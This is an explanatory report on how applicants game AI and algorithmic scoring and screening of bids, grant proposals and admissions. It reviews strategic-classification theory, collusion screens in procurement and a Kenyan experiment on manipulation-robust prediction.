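# How applicants adapt to AI systems that score and screen their submissions

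## How submissions are scored and screened, and what counts as gaming

Public buyers, research funders and universities increasingly use software to help choose among competing written submissions. Some programs grade bids, grant proposals or application essays. Others look for signs of cheating, such as rival firms secretly agreeing on prices. In this report, an applicant is anyone who seeks a favorable decision on a submission, including a bidder. Applicants may have a construction contract or several years of research money at stake, so they have good reason to find out what the software responds to and change their submissions accordingly.

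The newest of these programs are AI evaluators, which read a submission and produce a score, a ranking or a recommendation. They are usually built on a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Older software raised the same problem, and researchers learned much of what they know about applicants' behavior from it.

### Scores and screens

A score puts every submission on one scale so that a buyer or funder can rank them. A screen is a test that flags a few submissions, or the applicants behind them, for rejection or investigation. A scoring error moves a submission up or down the ranking, which matters mostly near the cut-off. A screening error either puts an honest applicant under suspicion (a false positive) or lets a dishonest one through (a false negative). Applicants try to stand out when they are being scored, but they only need to look ordinary to pass a screen.

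A system is a screen because of how people use its output, not how it calculates it. Since 2006, the Korean Fair Trade Commission has run a system that calculates a number for each large public tender, but investigators use the number only to pick out likely cases of collusion. According to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022), so many tenders received a high number that it became difficult to choose which to investigate. A funder can also turn a score into a screen by ranking all proposals and rejecting the lowest without full review, a first sort called triage. Some governments want AI to both score and screen. In 2026, eight Chinese agencies issued guidelines saying that AI should make recommendations to bid reviewers and also search for clues to bid-rigging, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

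### A tender

In the Chinese province of Zhejiang, a system built on Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, increasingly reads firms' bids for water projects. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (Ji, 2026), a newspaper report on AI and experts' discretion in bid evaluation, describes how the software first checks a bid for formal compliance, which covered 122 separate items in one river project with 288 bidders. It then compares the firm's past projects and credit record with provincial databases, analyzes the technical plan, and writes notes for a panel of experts, who alone score the bid. Officials later review the results and follow up on large gaps between the experts and the software, which somewhat limits the experts' freedom because they may have to explain why they disagreed.

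Other governments give the software a smaller role or have not yet decided what its role should be. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tested a language model on 268 past supplier applications and planned to pair it with a human assessor, as iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews* reported. As of October 2026, the United States had no federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

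A scoring auction is one way for a buyer to weigh a bid's quality points against its price. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation adopted, mainly from 2005. A proposal that just met the ministry's standard got 100 points, and one that exceeded it, for instance by disrupting traffic less, got more. The ministry divided each bidder's points by its price, gave the contract to the bidder with the highest ratio and paid the price that bidder had bid, provided it was under a secret maximum.

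Take two invented bidders for a stretch of road:

| Bidder | Quality points | Price (million yen) | Points per million yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |
| B | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |

B wins, although it charges 10 million yen more. It could have asked for up to 108 million yen and still have beaten A. Suppose B earned its extra 20 points by writing alone, so that its traffic plan reads better than A's but would not keep the cars moving any better. The ministry then pays an extra 10 million yen for nothing, and B has spent only what the writing cost. The manipulation cost is the money or time an applicant must spend, or the risk it must take, to move the score by a given amount without improving.

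The maximum number of points limits how far quality can offset a higher price. The Japanese ministry capped quality at 110 points until October 2005, then at 130, and from the start of 2007 at 170. With a cap of 110, a perfect proposal could beat an adequate one at a price up to 10% higher, and with a cap of 170, at a price up to 70% higher, if the secret maximum price allowed it. Bidders knew beforehand how many points each aspect carried but, Ortner and colleagues note, could not be sure what grade a proposal would get.

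### A grant proposal

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, receives 500 to 700 proposals a year in its main health research program and has funded fewer than 7% of them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection process. After an eligibility check, an algorithm suggests removing proposals that look unlikely to win funding, and human experts can confirm or overrule each suggestion. A pool of about 200 outside reviewers scores the remaining proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 reach an interview. The published procedure for a separate 2026 call from the foundation includes no such AI step. In that call, three specialists score each eligible proposal, a fourth joins if their scores differ significantly, and the best-scoring teams defend their plans in a 25-minute interview.

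Funders disagree about how much scoring and screening AI should do. The European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), bar reviewers from asking AI to assess a proposal or to summarize it in place of a full reading, even on their own computers. In a British cybersecurity funding call the same year, AI removed half of the applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the funder promised to reassess all of those applications, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

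### An application for admission

A university application typically holds a school record, test results, references and a personal essay. Software may have scored part of it before it arrives, because several English-language tests use computers to grade essays and recorded speech. The university's system checks that the file is complete. Some universities also use a program to rate the essay or summarize the file, and some check for forged documents and invented identities. An admissions officer then reads the file, often with these results, and the officer or a committee decides. Scoring and screening are harder to tell apart in admissions than in a tender because the same officer can receive a weak essay score and a doubt about who wrote the essay together.

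### What the software reads

Statistical screens mostly analyze who bid, at what price, and who won. Competing firms base their bids on their own costs, so their bids vary. Many screens therefore measure how far the bids in a tender spread around their average, on the assumption that firms in a cartel bid closer together. Other screens examine documents. Brazil's competition authority uses a tool called Cérebro to search for firms that take turns winning, similar wording in bids that rivals supposedly wrote separately, and suspicious file data. The OECD stresses that such patterns can have innocent causes. For example, if every builder's costs rise at once, prices rise together without any agreement. Authorities mostly treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and seldom as proof.

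Testing companies have used essay-scoring engines since the 1990s. These engines measure features of a text such as its length, grammatical errors and variety of vocabulary. Their makers weight each feature so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the marks human raters gave a set of earlier essays. The features tend to accompany good writing, but they don't directly measure the quality of the argument, which the raters were judging. The engine's scores can still agree closely with the raters' marks as long as writers don't write with the engine in mind.

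A language model reads the whole submission, along with instructions that usually include the scoring criteria, and can return a score, a comment or a preference. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI agents write background analyses of each proposal, and a final agent compares proposals two at a time and picks the stronger one. The lab ran over a thousand of these comparisons and turned the results into a full ranking with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. In Zhejiang, more than 30 water engineers spent about half a year marking up examples, because a general model could look in the wrong part of a bid for the information a criterion called for.

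Neither approach produces a fixed list of features and weights, so even the operator cannot predict which changes to a text will affect the result. That may make the evaluator harder to game than an essay-scoring engine, but it may also make gaming harder to notice. Ji warns that bidders may study what the AI favors and use AI to write bids to match.

### Gaming, improvement and fraud

Gaming means changing a submission so that its score rises but the quality the score is meant to measure does not. Improvement raises both. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define the distinction causally. An applicant's response to the evaluator is gaming if it changes the evaluator's prediction, Ŷ, but not the true quality, Y, and improvement if it causes Y to rise.

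One example is a company that filters job candidates partly by their contributions to open-source software. Candidates notice and contribute more. The extra work may make them better engineers, or it may only raise their scores, if contributing is merely something good engineers happen to do. The contributions look the same either way, so the evaluator's data may not show which happened. Early work on strategic classification, the study of decision rules when people know the rule and respond to it, treated every such change as manipulation. Newer models, including the one in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), allow for improvement and manipulation at the same time.

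Gaming in this sense is not always wrongdoing. A biologist who writes in a second language may use software to correct her grammar. Her score goes up although her research plan is no better, so the definition counts this as gaming. But if the evaluator had been marking her down for her English, the new score is probably more accurate.

An applicant commits fraud by knowingly misstating or hiding a fact that bears on the decision, as when a bidder claims credit for a bridge it never built or someone applies under an invented name to collect student aid. The legal tests vary by country. A firm that makes a real but mediocre plan look better by using the language of the scoring criteria, without lying, is gaming the process but not committing fraud. Bid-rigging, in which competitors agree beforehand who will win, generally breaks competition law however good the winning proposal is.

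Applicants have four broad ways of responding to an evaluator, and each leaves a different trace in the evidence.

- They can change the presentation. A research team reorders its proposal to follow the funder's criteria and leaves the experiments as they were.
- They can change the substance. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the plainest case, a student who studies and learns more in order to raise a test score.
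- They can send more applications. A researcher who used to write one proposal a year now drafts four with a language model.
- They can avoid the pattern that a screen looks for. A cartel that expects investigators to check for bunched prices spaces its losing bids further apart.

Sending more applications fits neither definition, because it need not change any application's score. It gives the applicant more chances and reviewers more to read. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, reports very high application volumes for some calls. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that people partly blame AI, but that tighter finances and fewer openings in some areas have also led researchers to apply more.

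Many competition authorities disclose little about their screens because cartels could use the information to avoid detection. But the OECD points out that a cartel could hide completely only by not raising prices at all, which would defeat its purpose.

### Why a good measure stops working

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. He had monetary policy in mind. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks had adopted certain measures of money as targets, and in most cases the link between the measure and inflation then broke down. People now usually state Goodhart's law in a later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

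Suppose that strong writers submit essays of about 600 words and weak writers about 300, and that none of them know the scoring engine gives points for length. The engine will sort the two groups correctly. Once the weak writers find out, they pad their essays to 600 words. Length then no longer indicates skill, but the engine still gives points for it because it was fitted to last year's essays.

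A score can also be a poor guide to quality among the top applicants even when no one has adapted to it. A funder with a 5% success rate picks only from the top of the ranking, which applicants reach partly by merit and partly by lucky errors in the score. If score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7 across all applicants, the correlation among the top-scoring 5% is only about 0.34. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that as the selected group shrinks, the correlation can approach zero or even turn negative, depending on how quality and error are distributed. So if winners' scores barely predict how well their projects turn out, that alone does not prove gaming. Establishing gaming also requires knowing how well the score predicted outcomes among similar applicants before they had a reason to respond to it.

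### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have come at the problem in five ways.

- Theory works out what applicants would do if they knew the rule and weighed the gain against the cost. It cannot show that real applicants know the rule or face those costs.
- Experiments on applicants change what people know or what they stand to gain, and so can establish cause, though usually with small stakes and over a short time.
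- Tests on evaluators, often called perturbation tests, alter a submission in one controlled way and record how the score changes. They reveal a weakness, but not whether any applicant uses it.
- Records of systems in use capture real applicants with real money at stake. They rarely measure true quality, which makes gaming hard to tell from improvement.
- Evaluations of rules compare results with and without a measure such as a limit on applications. They can show that it worked in one place for a time, but not that it will go on working once applicants have had years to learn it.

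## What models of strategic applicants predict

Researchers in strategic classification treat the contest between an evaluator and its applicants as a game in which the evaluator moves first. The evaluator is the institution that decides, with or without software. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version that most later work builds on. In it, the evaluator publishes a rule for accepting submissions, and each applicant reads the rule and may change their submission before sending it, at a cost. Both sides know what every change costs, so the evaluator can predict how applicants will respond to any rule and choose its rule accordingly.

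Let x be the submission an applicant would send if gaming were impossible, y any submission they could send instead, and c(x, y) the cost of turning x into y. Let f(y) be the value to the applicant of the decision on y, which is higher for acceptance than for rejection. The applicant then sends

Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)],

which means the submission with the largest benefit after subtracting its cost. Applicants who would get in anyway change nothing. The others look for the cheapest submission that would get in, and send it if it costs less than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues judge a rule by how often its decisions match what the original submissions deserved, so every change in this model counts as gaming.

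### Raising the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a funder scores proposals from 0 to 100. Without gaming, a proposal's score equals its true quality, and proposals of quality 70 or more deserve funding. Acceptance is worth 10 to every applicant, and each point added by gaming costs 1. Applicants who would exactly break even choose to game.

If the funder sets the threshold at 70, an applicant of quality 60 can buy the missing 10 points for 10, so everyone from 60 up gets in. If the funder expects this and sets the threshold at 80, an applicant of quality 69 would have to pay 11, which is more than the grant is worth, and so doesn't try. An applicant of quality 70 pays 10 and gets in. The funder now accepts exactly the applicants it wants, those of quality 70 or higher. But those between 70 and 80 have to pay for points that don't reflect the quality of their work, and the applicant at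 70 spends as much as the grant is worth.

With applicants spread evenly over the scale, the results look like this:

| Threshold | Who gets in (true quality) | Applicants misjudged | Average cost of getting in for deserving applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 and up | 10% | 0 |
| 75 | 65 and up | 5% | 0.4 |
| 80 | 70 and up | 0% | 1.7 |
| 85 | 75 and up | 5% | 3.8 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost in the last column the social burden. They prove that for a broad class of costs, an evaluator that becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming always increases this burden. Among the thresholds worth considering, 80 is the best for the funder but the worst for deserving applicants. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often accept a compromise between accuracy and social burden. A university might even drop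 a standardized test if it costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves the university's choices.

Real submissions have many features, and some are easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues show that the evaluator can still find a nearly optimal rule efficiently if costs are "separable", which roughly means that each submission can be assigned a number, and the cost of changing it to a higher-numbered one is the difference between the two numbers. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home. The cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 50 books, and the family doesn't have to read them.

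If raising any feature by two points takes twice as much effort as raising it by one, the best rule weights each feature in proportion to the effort needed per point. A feature that anyone can change without effort gets no weight, however well it predicted quality before applicants knew about it. A funder following this rule would ignore how often a proposal repeats the terms of the call and give more weight to, say, pilot data. The rule is limited because a feature can take a lot of effort to raise without having much to do with quality.

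### Unequal costs

So far every applicant has had to spend the same amount to gain a point. Now suppose that some need to spend only 0.5 per point, perhaps because their university employs professional grant writers, and others need to spend 2. The threshold is still 80. An applicant of quality 61 who needs 0.5 per point can gain the missing 19 points by spending 9.5, and gets in. An applicant of quality 72 who needs 2 per point would have to spend 16 to gain the missing 8 points, and stays out.

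Moving the threshold can't fix this. The funder would need a threshold of 90 to judge the low-cost group correctly and 75 to judge the high-cost group correctly. At any threshold in between, it funds some undeserving applicants from the low-cost group and turns away some deserving ones from the high-cost group. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that the errors always follow this pattern when one group's costs are higher and the evaluator has to use one rule for everybody. This holds even if the evaluator knows each group's costs exactly.

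Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. In the running example, suppose the funder is very reluctant to reject deserving applicants and so has set the threshold at 75. If it then subsidizes the high-cost group, cutting their cost per point from 2 to 1, it can raise the threshold to 80 without losing any deserving applicant from that group. A high-cost applicant of quality 75 paid nothing before the subsidy and now pays 5, while one of quality 72 used to pay 6 and now pays 8. The low-cost group also faces the higher threshold, so only the funder gains.

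Groups can also fare differently even when each point is equally hard for everyone to gain, if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which put qualified people who write in a second language further below the threshold. Raising the threshold widens the gap in burden between the groups. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They used real scores but had to assume how hard it is to raise one.

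### When gaming is nearly free

As the cost of gaining a point falls, the funder has to raise the threshold. At 0.5 units per point, the right threshold is 90. At a third of a unit, it is 100, the top of the scale, and at any lower cost no threshold can keep out all the undeserving applicants. At 0.1 units per point, someone with a worthless proposal can get a perfect score for 10 units. The funder then can't infer quality from the score and can only accept everyone or reject everyone. A language model that rewrites a proposal to fit the criteria in a few minutes probably lowers the cost of better presentation, but it does much less to lower the cost of obtaining pilot data.

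Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, illustrate the same problem with books. An evaluator that counts an applicant's books must require more of them as they get cheaper, eventually more than a study can hold. They also prove that the best achievable result, counting both accuracy and what deserving applicants spend, can never improve when gaming costs fall for everyone. High manipulation costs therefore help deserving applicants as a group, provided the evaluator can fit its rule to those costs. This is consistent with the findings on unequal costs, which concern a single rule applied to groups with different costs.

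### When applicants can also improve

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, also model applicants who can improve, which takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score further. They find that an evaluator that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold, which can push applicants to improve.

In a simplified version, suppose gaming costs 2 and adds 5 points to the score, while improving costs 6 and adds 15 points to both score and quality. With a threshold of 70, an applicant of quality 66 games, because 5 points are enough. With a threshold of 80, gaming would leave this applicant at 71, so they improve instead, reach 81 and deserve to get in. An applicant of quality 77, who already deserved acceptance, now has to game to get in. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh likewise find that under the higher threshold unqualified people game less and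 qualified people game more. In all the cases they analyze, those just below the threshold still prefer to game.

The higher threshold can also discourage people. An applicant of quality 60 who would have improved to clear 70 gives up because they can't reach 80. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's result depends partly on an assumption that makes this less of a problem: unqualified applicants' scores span a narrower range than the band in which people choose to improve. The result also requires that improvement not be too burdensome, since otherwise everyone who responds does so by gaming. These conditions are more plausible for applicants who narrowly missed funding last year than for newcomers who have no laboratory.

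### Secrecy

If applicants must know the scoring rule to game it, the evaluator might hide it. In the running example, perfect secrecy would be ideal because applicants with no idea what raises the score would send their original proposals. The funder could then leave the threshold at 70 and make no mistakes, without burdening anyone.

Hardt and colleagues object that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Volunteers in Germany, for example, collected people's credit records to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring firm. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which mentions that case, studies what happens when applicants have to guess the rule. It defines the price of opacity as the evaluator's error rate when applicants respond to their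 guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

A small error in applicants' guess about the threshold can lead to many wrongful rejections. Suppose the funder keeps its threshold of 80 secret and everyone believes it is 79. The guess is wrong only about scores between 79 and 80, which would be 1% of applicants if nobody gamed. But everyone from 70 to 79 now games their score up to 79 and fails, and those between 79 and 80 see no need to game at all. The funder had raised the threshold because it expected deserving applicants to game their way over it. Instead, it rejects every deserving applicant who would score below 80 without gaming, which is 10% of all applicants.

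Ghalme and colleagues tested how hiding a scoring rule affects its accuracy, using simulated borrowers and 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site. When borrowers knew the rule, one designed to account for gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary rule without gaming. When they had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and even after 4,096 results it was still about 4 points lower. With few results to learn from, roughly half of the qualified borrowers who would have got a loan under an open rule were turned down. One simulated borrower would have been approved if she had changed nothing, but nearly everyone she could observe had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused.

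Hiding the scoring rule can make adapting harder for some applicants than for others, because people with well-informed friends guess the rule better. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyzes applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In this model, secrecy also raises the guaranteed upper limit on the evaluator's mistakes, by a factor that grows with the weight applicants give to older rules.

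Hiding the rule can sometimes help the evaluator. Ghalme and colleagues show that the price of opacity can be negative when applicants' wrong guesses about the rule happen to cancel out the evaluator's own errors. An evaluator that could predict those guesses could also adjust its rule for them. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) lets the evaluator choose both its rule and how much of it to reveal, and argues that full disclosure isn't always best. On balance, the theory gives little support to the common practice of fitting a rule as if applicants knew it and then hiding it from them.

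### Randomness

An evaluator can also publish its rule in full but make some decisions partly at random. Suppose the funder rejects everyone below 65, accepts everyone above about 75, and in between raises the chance of acceptance by just under 10 percentage points per point of score. Because a grant is worth 10, an extra point brings an expected gain of slightly less than 1 but costs 1, so nobody gains by gaming. The funder misjudges about 2.5% of applicants, compared with none at a fixed threshold of 80, but deserving applicants no longer spend anything on gaming.

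Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus what deserving applicants spend, in units where acceptance is worth 1. By that measure, the fixed threshold scores 0.95 and the lottery about 0.975. They prove that, under fairly natural assumptions about costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game.

Chance helps most when gaming costs little. At a cost of 0.1 per point, the best fixed rule is to reject everyone, which misjudges the 30% of applicants who deserve funding. If the probability of acceptance starts at zero for a score of 40 and rises by just under one percentage point with each further point, nobody games and the funder misjudges about 21% of applicants, but it still rejects more than half of the deserving ones. In Braverman and Garg's smallest example, which has only two kinds of applicant, chance raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

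Their main objection to such rules is that applicants may not trust the funder to follow them. Once everyone has sent an honest proposal, the funder can see who deserves funding and would do better to ignore the lottery and accept everyone from 70 up. If applicants expect that, they will game after all. The funder therefore has to commit to the lottery in advance, for instance by law or by letting someone else make the draw. In some settings, however, the law requires that identical applicants get identical outcomes, which a lottery does not guarantee. Where many universities choose among the same applicants, each has little reason to stick to a lottery that mostly benefits the others.

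Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to give the evaluator noisier information, for example by restricting what it may look at. In some of their examples, noise makes decisions both more accurate and fairer between groups that differ in how easily they can change their scores. But all of this work assumes a single score, and an applicant can change many features of a written proposal.

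### A screen that strengthens a cartel

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the applicants are firms that compete with each other repeatedly, a reasonable-looking test for collusion can make collusion possible where it was not before.

Competition authorities often look for sudden changes in prices, because a jump may mean that a cartel has formed and a fall may mean that one has collapsed. Suppose two firms bid for one contract after another. Doing the work costs them nothing, the buyer pays at most 100, and the lowest bid wins. Each firm values profit from the next contract at 40% of the same profit from the current one.

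Without a regulator, the firms can't keep prices up. If both bid 100 and share the work, each expects 50 now, 20 from the next contract, 8 from the one after that and so on, or about 83 in total. A firm that bids just under 100 gets nearly 100 at once, so it earns more by undercutting its rival, even if the rival punishes it by bidding zero forever after. Because both firms know this, the price falls to zero.

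Now suppose a regulator announces that after a certain number of contracts it will check the winning bids, and will investigate both firms if the price ever moved by more than 10 and stayed at the new level. The firms agree to bid 100 each time and to bid zero forever if anyone cheats. Cheating now starts a price war, and the sudden price change triggers an investigation that brings the cheater a large penalty. If the penalty is large enough, nobody cheats, and the buyer pays 100 instead of nothing, as before the announcement.

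On the last contract before the check, a firm could undercut the others slightly without changing the price enough to trigger an investigation. The firms therefore agree to bid 90 on that contract, because any lower bid would be more than 10 below the earlier price and would trigger one. The cartel passes the test, and the regulator's threat of investigation in effect enforces the cartel's agreement.

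### Safe tests

The test backfires because a cartel can make an innocent firm fail it. Ortner and colleagues therefore look for tests that no cartel can use in this way. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable one in that auction, given how the other firms behave. A test is asymptotically safe, or just safe, if every competitive firm passes with a probability of at least

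1 − G(M),

where M is the number of rounds of bidding the regulator examines and G(M), the limit on the rate of false positives, shrinks to zero as M grows. This has to hold under all market conditions the regulator considers possible, and even if all the firm's rivals are colluding. The price-change test fails on that last condition, since an honest firm can find itself in the middle of someone else's price war.

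The main result is that safe tests create essentially no new ways to collude. A cartel holds together because each member fears what the others will do if it cheats. Under a safe test, a member can leave the cartel before monitoring starts and compete from then on, making no loss on its bids and almost certainly passing the test. The test can therefore add at most the false positive rate times the penalty to the cartel's threats. With a penalty of 1,000, a false positive rate of 20% would add 200, while a rate of 0.1% would add 1. A low false positive rate thus protects honest firms and also stops the cartel from using the regulator against its own members.

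A safe test can also reduce collusion. One such test flags firms that often lose auctions by very small margins. If preparing a bid costs money, a competitive firm must expect a decent profit when it wins, so it would cut its price slightly to win the auctions it narrowly loses. Narrow losses should therefore be rare. If every bid costs at least 2% of the maximum price to prepare, a competitive firm should lose by 0.1% or less in at most about 5% of auctions. Colluding firms may submit nearly equal bids far more often. In a simple case with two firms, Ortner and colleagues prove that this test can end collusion entirely if the firms are only just patient enough to collude without it.

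Cartels that survive will have learned to pass a safe test, so in theory the test should almost never flag anyone. A regulator therefore can't judge it by counting the cartels it catches. Some Japanese bidders may already have adapted by keeping their bids apart, but the resulting gap between bids is itself suspicious.

Several popular screens are not safe, because a cartel can cause an honest firm to fail them. One compares how different firms' bids respond to their circumstances, but an honest firm facing a cartel will not bid like the cartel's members. Another looks for firms that become less likely to win after winning a lot of work, but a cartel can arrange its bids so that another firm shows that pattern. Regulators can still use these screens safely if they investigate only firms that also fail a safe test, though some cartels will then pass. The proof also depends on firms being able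 to punish each other over many auctions, so it does not apply directly to essay or grant fraud, where applicants seldom work together for long.

### Known costs, known rules and best responses

These predictions depend on assumptions that only observation can check. Most models assume that the evaluator knows what gaming costs. If a point costs 0.5 and the funder thinks it costs 1, the threshold of 80 lets in everyone from 60 up, just as the naive threshold of 70 would if a point did cost 1. But when Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of spammers' costs were well off. When costs follow no simple pattern, however, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even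 a rule that no small change would improve can be hard to find. The next section describes an attempt to measure the costs directly, in an experiment in Kenya.

Most models also assume that applicants know the rule from the start. Milli and colleagues point out that people usually learn it bit by bit, as when self-published romance authors used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. The researchers suggest raising the threshold gradually as applicants learn.

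Finally, the models assume that everyone responds in the best possible way, which Milli and colleagues think unlikely. Some applicants will not bother, and others will object to gaming on principle. Suppose that in the running example only some applicants, equally common at every level of quality, respond as the model predicts, and the rest send their original proposals. With a threshold of 70, the funder's only mistakes are accepting undeserving applicants who game, while with a threshold of 80 they are rejecting deserving applicants who don't. The higher threshold is therefore more accurate only if more than half of applicants respond. At 75 the funder misjudges 5% of applicants whatever that share is, so 75 is a sensible choice until someone measures how many respond.

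## Experiments on how applicants respond

An evaluator that knows how hard it is for applicants to game its scoring can, in theory, choose a rule that stays accurate after they respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya. They measured how much money it took to change people's behavior, designed a scoring rule that accounted for those costs, and compared it with an ordinary rule, both when people knew the rule and when they didn't.

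### Paying people for how they use their phones

Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan from an app that chose borrowers by analyzing how they used their phones. Some applicants had already learned to game the apps. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

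Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people instead. It recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery levels, and gave every participant a new "challenge" each week. In the main challenges, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from that week's phone use alone that they had, for example, a high income.

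The researchers already knew each participant's income, and making more phone calls for a week doesn't raise it. So if participants changed their behavior to earn more under the rule, they were gaming it rather than improving.

### What it costs to send another text

In some weeks, the researchers paid participants a flat amount, which showed how they naturally used their phones. In other weeks, they rewarded a single behavior, for example with 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. They chose the behavior and the rate at random, so a consistent difference between people on different rates had to come from the money.

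They used a simple model to turn these responses into costs. Suppose someone naturally sends x₀ texts a week, actually sends x, and earns β cents per text. Their net gain is

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²,

where c is the manipulation cost. Because of the square, each extra text is more of a bother than the last. The person does best by sending

x = x₀ + β/c

texts, so doubling the reward doubles the number of extra texts. Participants' behavior roughly fitted this pattern, although they seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. The estimated costs differed enormously between behaviors:

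| Behavior | Manipulation cost c | Extra actions per cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easy to change because they cost little to send, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones because people have more control over them. Complicated features, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, were even harder to change. Some features that predicted income or intelligence relatively well, including the phone's average battery level, were easy to manipulate.

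Participants also differed in how easily they could game the system. Those who called their technical skills advanced found it about 9% easier than others did, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

### Building the costs into the rule

Both of the rules in the experiment were linear. They paid a fixed amount, α, plus or minus β for each call or text that counted. The researchers fitted the ordinary rule with LASSO, a standard form of linear regression that drops features that add little. It chooses the weights that work best on natural behavior, as if nobody would respond to them. The strategy-robust rule instead chooses the weights that will work best after people respond. With one feature, and with y as the payment a person's true characteristics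 call for, it minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))².

The weight β appears twice because it determines both what the rule pays for each text and how many extra texts people send.

Gaming causes payment errors because people game by different amounts. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the rule could subtract that amount from every payment. Suppose a rule pays 1 cent per text, and half the participants send 40 extra texts while the other half send 10. Gaming adds an average of 25 cents to each payment. If the rule subtracts 25 cents from everyone, it still overpays the first group by 15 cents and underpays the second by 15. If the rule instead pays half a cent per text, people send half as many extra texts and earn half as much for each. Halving the weight on texting therefore cuts the errors to a quarter, or just under 4 cents.

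When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained differences between people out of their model, it ranked the experiment's disclosed rules no better than if it had assumed that nobody would game them.

The two rules for guessing income illustrate the adjustment. The researchers allowed each rule at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen.

| Feature | Ordinary rule (cents per action) | Strategy-robust rule (cents per action) |
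|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | not used |
| Text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.12 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters. In the researchers' simulations, the simpler approach of banning every feature that people can easily game threw away useful information and sometimes left LASSO with no feature predictive enough to use.

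### Secret and disclosed rules

In the last phase, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a characteristic for the app to guess, such as income, marital status or performance on an intelligence test. They also randomly chose which rule would set the payment and whether the participant could see it. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the rule's weights and could use a calculator to work out what they would earn.

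The table gives the typical gap in dollars (the root mean squared error) between what people received and what their true characteristics called for, averaged over all the characteristics. The first row is calculated from weeks when nobody had a reason to game the system.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
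| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When people knew the rules, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.021). When the rules were secret, the robust rule was only 2% better, which could be due to chance (p = 0.089). For income alone, the gap under disclosure was 5%, which could easily be due to chance because there were fewer than 100 weekly observations per rule.

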